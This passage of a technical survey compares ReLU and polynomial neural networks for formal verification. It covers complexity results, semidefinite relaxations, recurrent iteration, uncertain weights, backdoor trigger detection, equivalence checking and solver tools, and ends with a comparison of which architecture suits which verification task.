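f(x) = |a₁'x| + ... + |aₙ'x|.

For any x, f(x) is the largest value of (s₁a₁ + ... + sₙaₙ)'x over all choices of signs sᵢ. The maximum of f on the unit sphere is therefore the length of the longest vector s₁a₁ + ... + sₙaₙ. The entry of this vector for edge (i, j) is sᵢ − sⱼ up to sign, which is ±2 if the edge is cut and 0 otherwise. So the maximum is twice the square root of the number of edges in the largest cut. For the five-cycle, the maximum is exactly 4.

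Computing an eigenvalue gives the maximum of a bilinear layer over the same sphere. For the ReLU layer, the hardness result of Briët, Regev and Saket implies that, unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method that gives valid upper bounds overestimates the maximum by a factor of nearly √(π/2), or about 1.25, on some networks.

Robustness within a Euclidean distance r shows the same contrast. For one bilinear layer, it is a trust-region problem. A ReLU network can clamp its inputs to a small box inside the ball, so verifying it on a ball is at least as hard as on a box. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that his proof of membership in co-NP fails for the Euclidean distance because the ball adds a quadratic constraint to the linear program. For a claim about a margin m, we can avoid this problem by looking for the nearest counterexample. If we fix which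 units are active, the inputs with m ≤ 0 form a polyhedron, and its closest point to the original input is a projection onto one of its faces. The coordinates of that point are short rational numbers, and a checker only needs to compare its distance with r.

### ReLU as a system of quadratic constraints

The equation y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

The last condition makes y either 0 or x, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. A product unit h = ab is already a quadratic equation. Both kinds of network therefore lead to a quadratic problem with quadratic constraints, and the same basic semidefinite relaxation applies to both.

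Its matrix needs one row for the constant 1, one for each input and one for each hidden unit. For MNIST images and two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, that makes 1,297 rows. A two-layer bilinear network with 256 first-layer products needs 1,041, because its output is a quadratic form in those products. If the same output is expanded into a quartic in the inputs, level two of the Lasserre hierarchy needs 308,505 rows. The 1,041-row program usually gives a weaker bound than the Lasserre program because it leaves out most degree-four products of inputs.

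The two-unit network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows what the relaxation gains over a linear one. The network's true maximum is 2. The usual linear relaxation bounds each unit separately. Each unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, so its output y is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

The quadratic constraints connect the units. Let z₁ and z₂ be their inputs and y₁ and y₂ their outputs, and set tᵢ = 2yᵢ − zᵢ. The equation yᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 then becomes tᵢ² = zᵢ². Adding the two equations gives

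t₁² + t₂² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4,

so t₁ + t₂ is at most 2√2. The output is x₁ + (t₁ + t₂)/2, which is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The basic relaxation gives exactly this bound. If both units square their inputs instead, the output is 2x₁² + 2x₂², and the relaxation finds its true maximum, 4.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced semidefinite certificates for neural networks in two papers in 2018. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, they trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST together with its certificate, and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise its test error above 35%. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* used the quadratic encoding above and left only 20% of test images uncertified on a network of the type used in the first paper. On a network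 trained against attacks but not for any certificate, the semidefinite bound left 18% uncertified and the linear bound left 100%, while an attack succeeded on 9%. These networks were small and fully connected, but the semidefinite programs were still slow to solve.

More recently, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) looked for additional quadratic constraints in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*. They fitted quadratic inequalities to sample points of an activation function and then proved them with sum-of-squares certificates. For ReLU networks, they tightened the relaxation by using dependencies between units and narrower local bounds. Sum-of-squares methods are thus useful for both polynomial and ReLU networks.

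### Depth and repeated passes

ReLU verification stays in NP as layers are added, because the list of active units grows only in proportion to the network. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four units per layer, if the number of layers can grow. Verification takes polynomial time for networks of width one, and its complexity for width two is an open question.

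They also study what happens when a width-four network repeatedly takes its own output as input, as a recurrent network without external input does. The question is whether any start in a given box reaches a given target region within T passes. If the total number of layers is bounded, so is the number of units, and linear programming answers the question in polynomial time. The difficulty then rises with the limit on T:

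| Limit on the number of passes | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T counts towards the length of the problem | NP-complete |
| T is written in binary, so 30 digits allow a billion passes | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

NEXP is the analogue of NP in which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose memory is a tape of zeros and ones. The network stores the tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The gap between these intervals lets a continuous, piecewise linear function read the digit. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit then shifts the tape by one place.

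Most numbers in the starting box contain the digits 0 and 2, so they don't represent a tape. The network's fourth coordinate records whether it has read such a digit. This coordinate never decreases, and the target region requires it to be zero, so invalid starts can't produce false alarms. The construction relies on expanding small differences by a factor of four at each step. Bournez and colleagues suspect that networks that never increase distances are easier to verify over many passes.

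The same paper shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, given a small tolerance and six units per layer, but the theorem excludes polynomials. Deep polynomial networks have their own difficulty, because running one exactly can take exponential time. Each squaring can double the number of digits, so L layers can multiply it by 2^L. Deciding whether the output at a given input is positive amounts to finding the sign of a number defined by a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that. With three layers, though, the numbers are only about eight times as long.

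### When the weights are uncertain

Verifying ReLU networks stays in NP because their weights are known constants, so the unknown inputs are never multiplied by each other. If the weights can also vary, for instance because of memory faults, products of unknowns appear. Two successive layers with unknown weights a and b turn an input x into abx. Wurm's 2026 paper proves that verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without nonlinear units. The problem remains hard when each weight can vary only within a very short interval. Training is hard for a similar reason. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* credits Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow with showing that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a two-layer network without nonlinear units can reach a given training error.

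Some claims are harder to verify, even with fixed weights. A backdoor trigger is a single change that works on every input in a given set, so detecting one combines "there exists" with "for all". For ReLU networks and triggers built from a finite list of values, Wurm proves that detection is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no detector can work using only polynomially many ordinary robustness checks.

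### Equality and averages

A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a whole region, which is why one random evaluation can test polynomial networks for equality. ReLU networks offer no such guarantee. On the box from 0 to 1, the unit

ReLU(x₁ + ... + xₙ − n + 1)

is zero except near the corner where all inputs equal 1. The region where it is positive has volume 1/n!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20 inputs. Adding this unit to a network changes the function, but a random test would almost certainly miss the change. Wurm lists exact equivalence of ReLU networks as co-NP-complete.

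Polynomial networks have an advantage only in checking exact equality. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks agree to within ε is co-NP-complete. For polynomial networks with two or more layers, this is also a hard maximisation problem.

Polynomial networks have a clearer advantage in computing averages over Gaussian inputs. The output of a two-layer network is a weighted sum of products of two quadratic forms, so the formula behind the Gaussian similarity score gives its exact average with a few matrix multiplications. In the first two-layer example, h₁² + h₂², each square averages 4, so the output averages 8. The amount of computation grows quickly with depth, because the average of a product of linear functions is a sum over all ways to pair them. Four functions can be paired in three ways and eight in 105,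 and a three-layer network involves a great many products of eight linear functions.

The average output of a ReLU unit with input w'x also has an exact formula, |w|/√(2π), but the inputs to second-layer units are no longer Gaussian, and there is no general closed formula for their averages. Sampling usually gives a good estimate for either kind of network, so the exact formula is mainly useful when someone needs a proven average.

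### Solvers and scale

Branch and bound suits ReLU units especially well because splitting the range of a unit's input at zero makes the unit linear on each side, which removes its relaxation error. After finitely many splits, the remaining problems are exact linear programs, so the search ends even if the smallest margin is zero. For a product, halving the ranges of both factors only divides the worst relaxation error by four, so the error never reaches zero.

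The tools for ReLU networks are also far more developed. Research groups run their verifiers on shared benchmarks in an annual competition, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. Many of the benchmarks use ReLU networks, and recent sets have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because a verifier only has to split units whose input can change sign within the domain, and a large network may have few of these if the domain is small. According to Bournez and colleagues, the number of these units determines how much computation complete solvers need in practice.

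VPN, the dedicated verifier for polynomial networks, works on much smaller models and already fails at degree eight. But no published benchmark appears to compare the two architectures at the same accuracy, on the same images, and with the same domain and time limit. The competition results show what ReLU verifiers can handle, but they don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of years of engineering.

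### Which one to choose

For an image classifier that must withstand changes of up to a small ε in every pixel, a ReLU network is the safer choice today. If no unit changes sign within the box of allowed inputs, the network is linear there and one formula gives the smallest margin. If some units do change sign, mature software can treat each sign as a separate case. A polynomial network is smooth, so its gradient and curvature give good bounds on small boxes, but these bounds still have an error of order ε², which can grow rapidly from layer to layer.

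A polynomial network becomes the better choice when the domain is a sphere or a Euclidean ball and one layer is enough, because exact bounds for a bilinear layer can be computed in polynomial time. For a ReLU layer, this is impossible in general unless P equals NP. Polynomial networks are also preferable if the main task is to check that a rewritten network still computes the same function.

Another argument for small polynomial networks with several layers is that a designer can estimate before training how much computation exact algebraic verification will take. Alexandr and colleagues object that existing verification methods reveal little about how a network's architecture determines how hard it is to verify. For wide polynomial networks, the number of critical points follows from the layer sizes and the degree, whereas the number of ReLU units that need splitting depends on the trained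 weights and the input. The estimate may well be useful with five or ten inputs, but with 784 inputs and two wide layers it mostly confirms that the exact method is infeasible.
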